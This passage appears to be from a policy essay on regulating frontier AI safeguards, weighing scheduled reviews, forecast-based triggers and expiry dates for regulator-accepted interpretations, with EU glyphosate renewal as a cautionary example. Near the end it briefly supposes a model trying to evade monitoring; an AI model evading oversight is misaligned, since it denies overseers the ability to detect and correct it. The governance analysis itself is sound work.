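Scheduled review is the simplest remedy and the easiest to enforce, because anyone can see a missed date. The time between reviews should depend on the subject. A yearly look at who in a company is responsible for risk is probably enough, but a year is too long to wait between cyberattack tests. Very short intervals also cause problems, as Anthropic's rushed tests showed, and a regulator that receives twenty reports a month may not read any of them properly.

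Tying action to a forecast gives people time to prepare. A company could promise to finish its next level of safeguards once it sees a 20% chance that a model will need them within six months, and the estimate could come from the shared forecasts that the Code allows. The forecasts made in 2026 are evidence against relying on the central estimate. AISI, which has no product to sell, underestimated progress all year. Lifland and colleagues, who study AI timelines professionally, also had to revise their forecasts quickly. In August, the most bullish of them put a 50% chance on AI that could replace a company's human researchers before 2029, and by November all of them thought this was likely in 2027. A trigger set at a low probability allows for errors of this size. It will sometimes make a company finish safeguards months before it needs them, but that is a small drawback compared with not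 having them in time.

The strongest remedy would be for regulators to accept a company's reading of "adequate" for only a fixed period, such as six months. If the company did not make its case again by then, stricter safeguards would apply automatically, such as keeping the model from new customers or limiting its use by staff. At present a reading usually stays in force until someone objects, so delay favours the company. An expiry date would give the company, which also has the evidence, a reason to act quickly.

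European pesticide law shows how such a default can fail. The EU approves active substances for a limited period, and manufacturers must apply for renewal. But the law also extends an approval when the review runs late for reasons beyond the manufacturer's control. In December 2022 the Commission extended its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate for a year because EU agencies had not finished assessing it. The extension removed the pressure to decide that the expiry date was meant to create.

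The same would happen in AI if a short-staffed regulator had to renew dozens of interpretations at once. It would either approve them without proper review or delay harmless models because no official was free to review them. A regulator could limit the damage by applying the default only to the few interpretations that matter most, such as a company's claim that its monitoring can still catch a model trying to evade it. If the regulator were late, the existing safeguards could stay in place for models already on the market, while a more capable model would have to wait.
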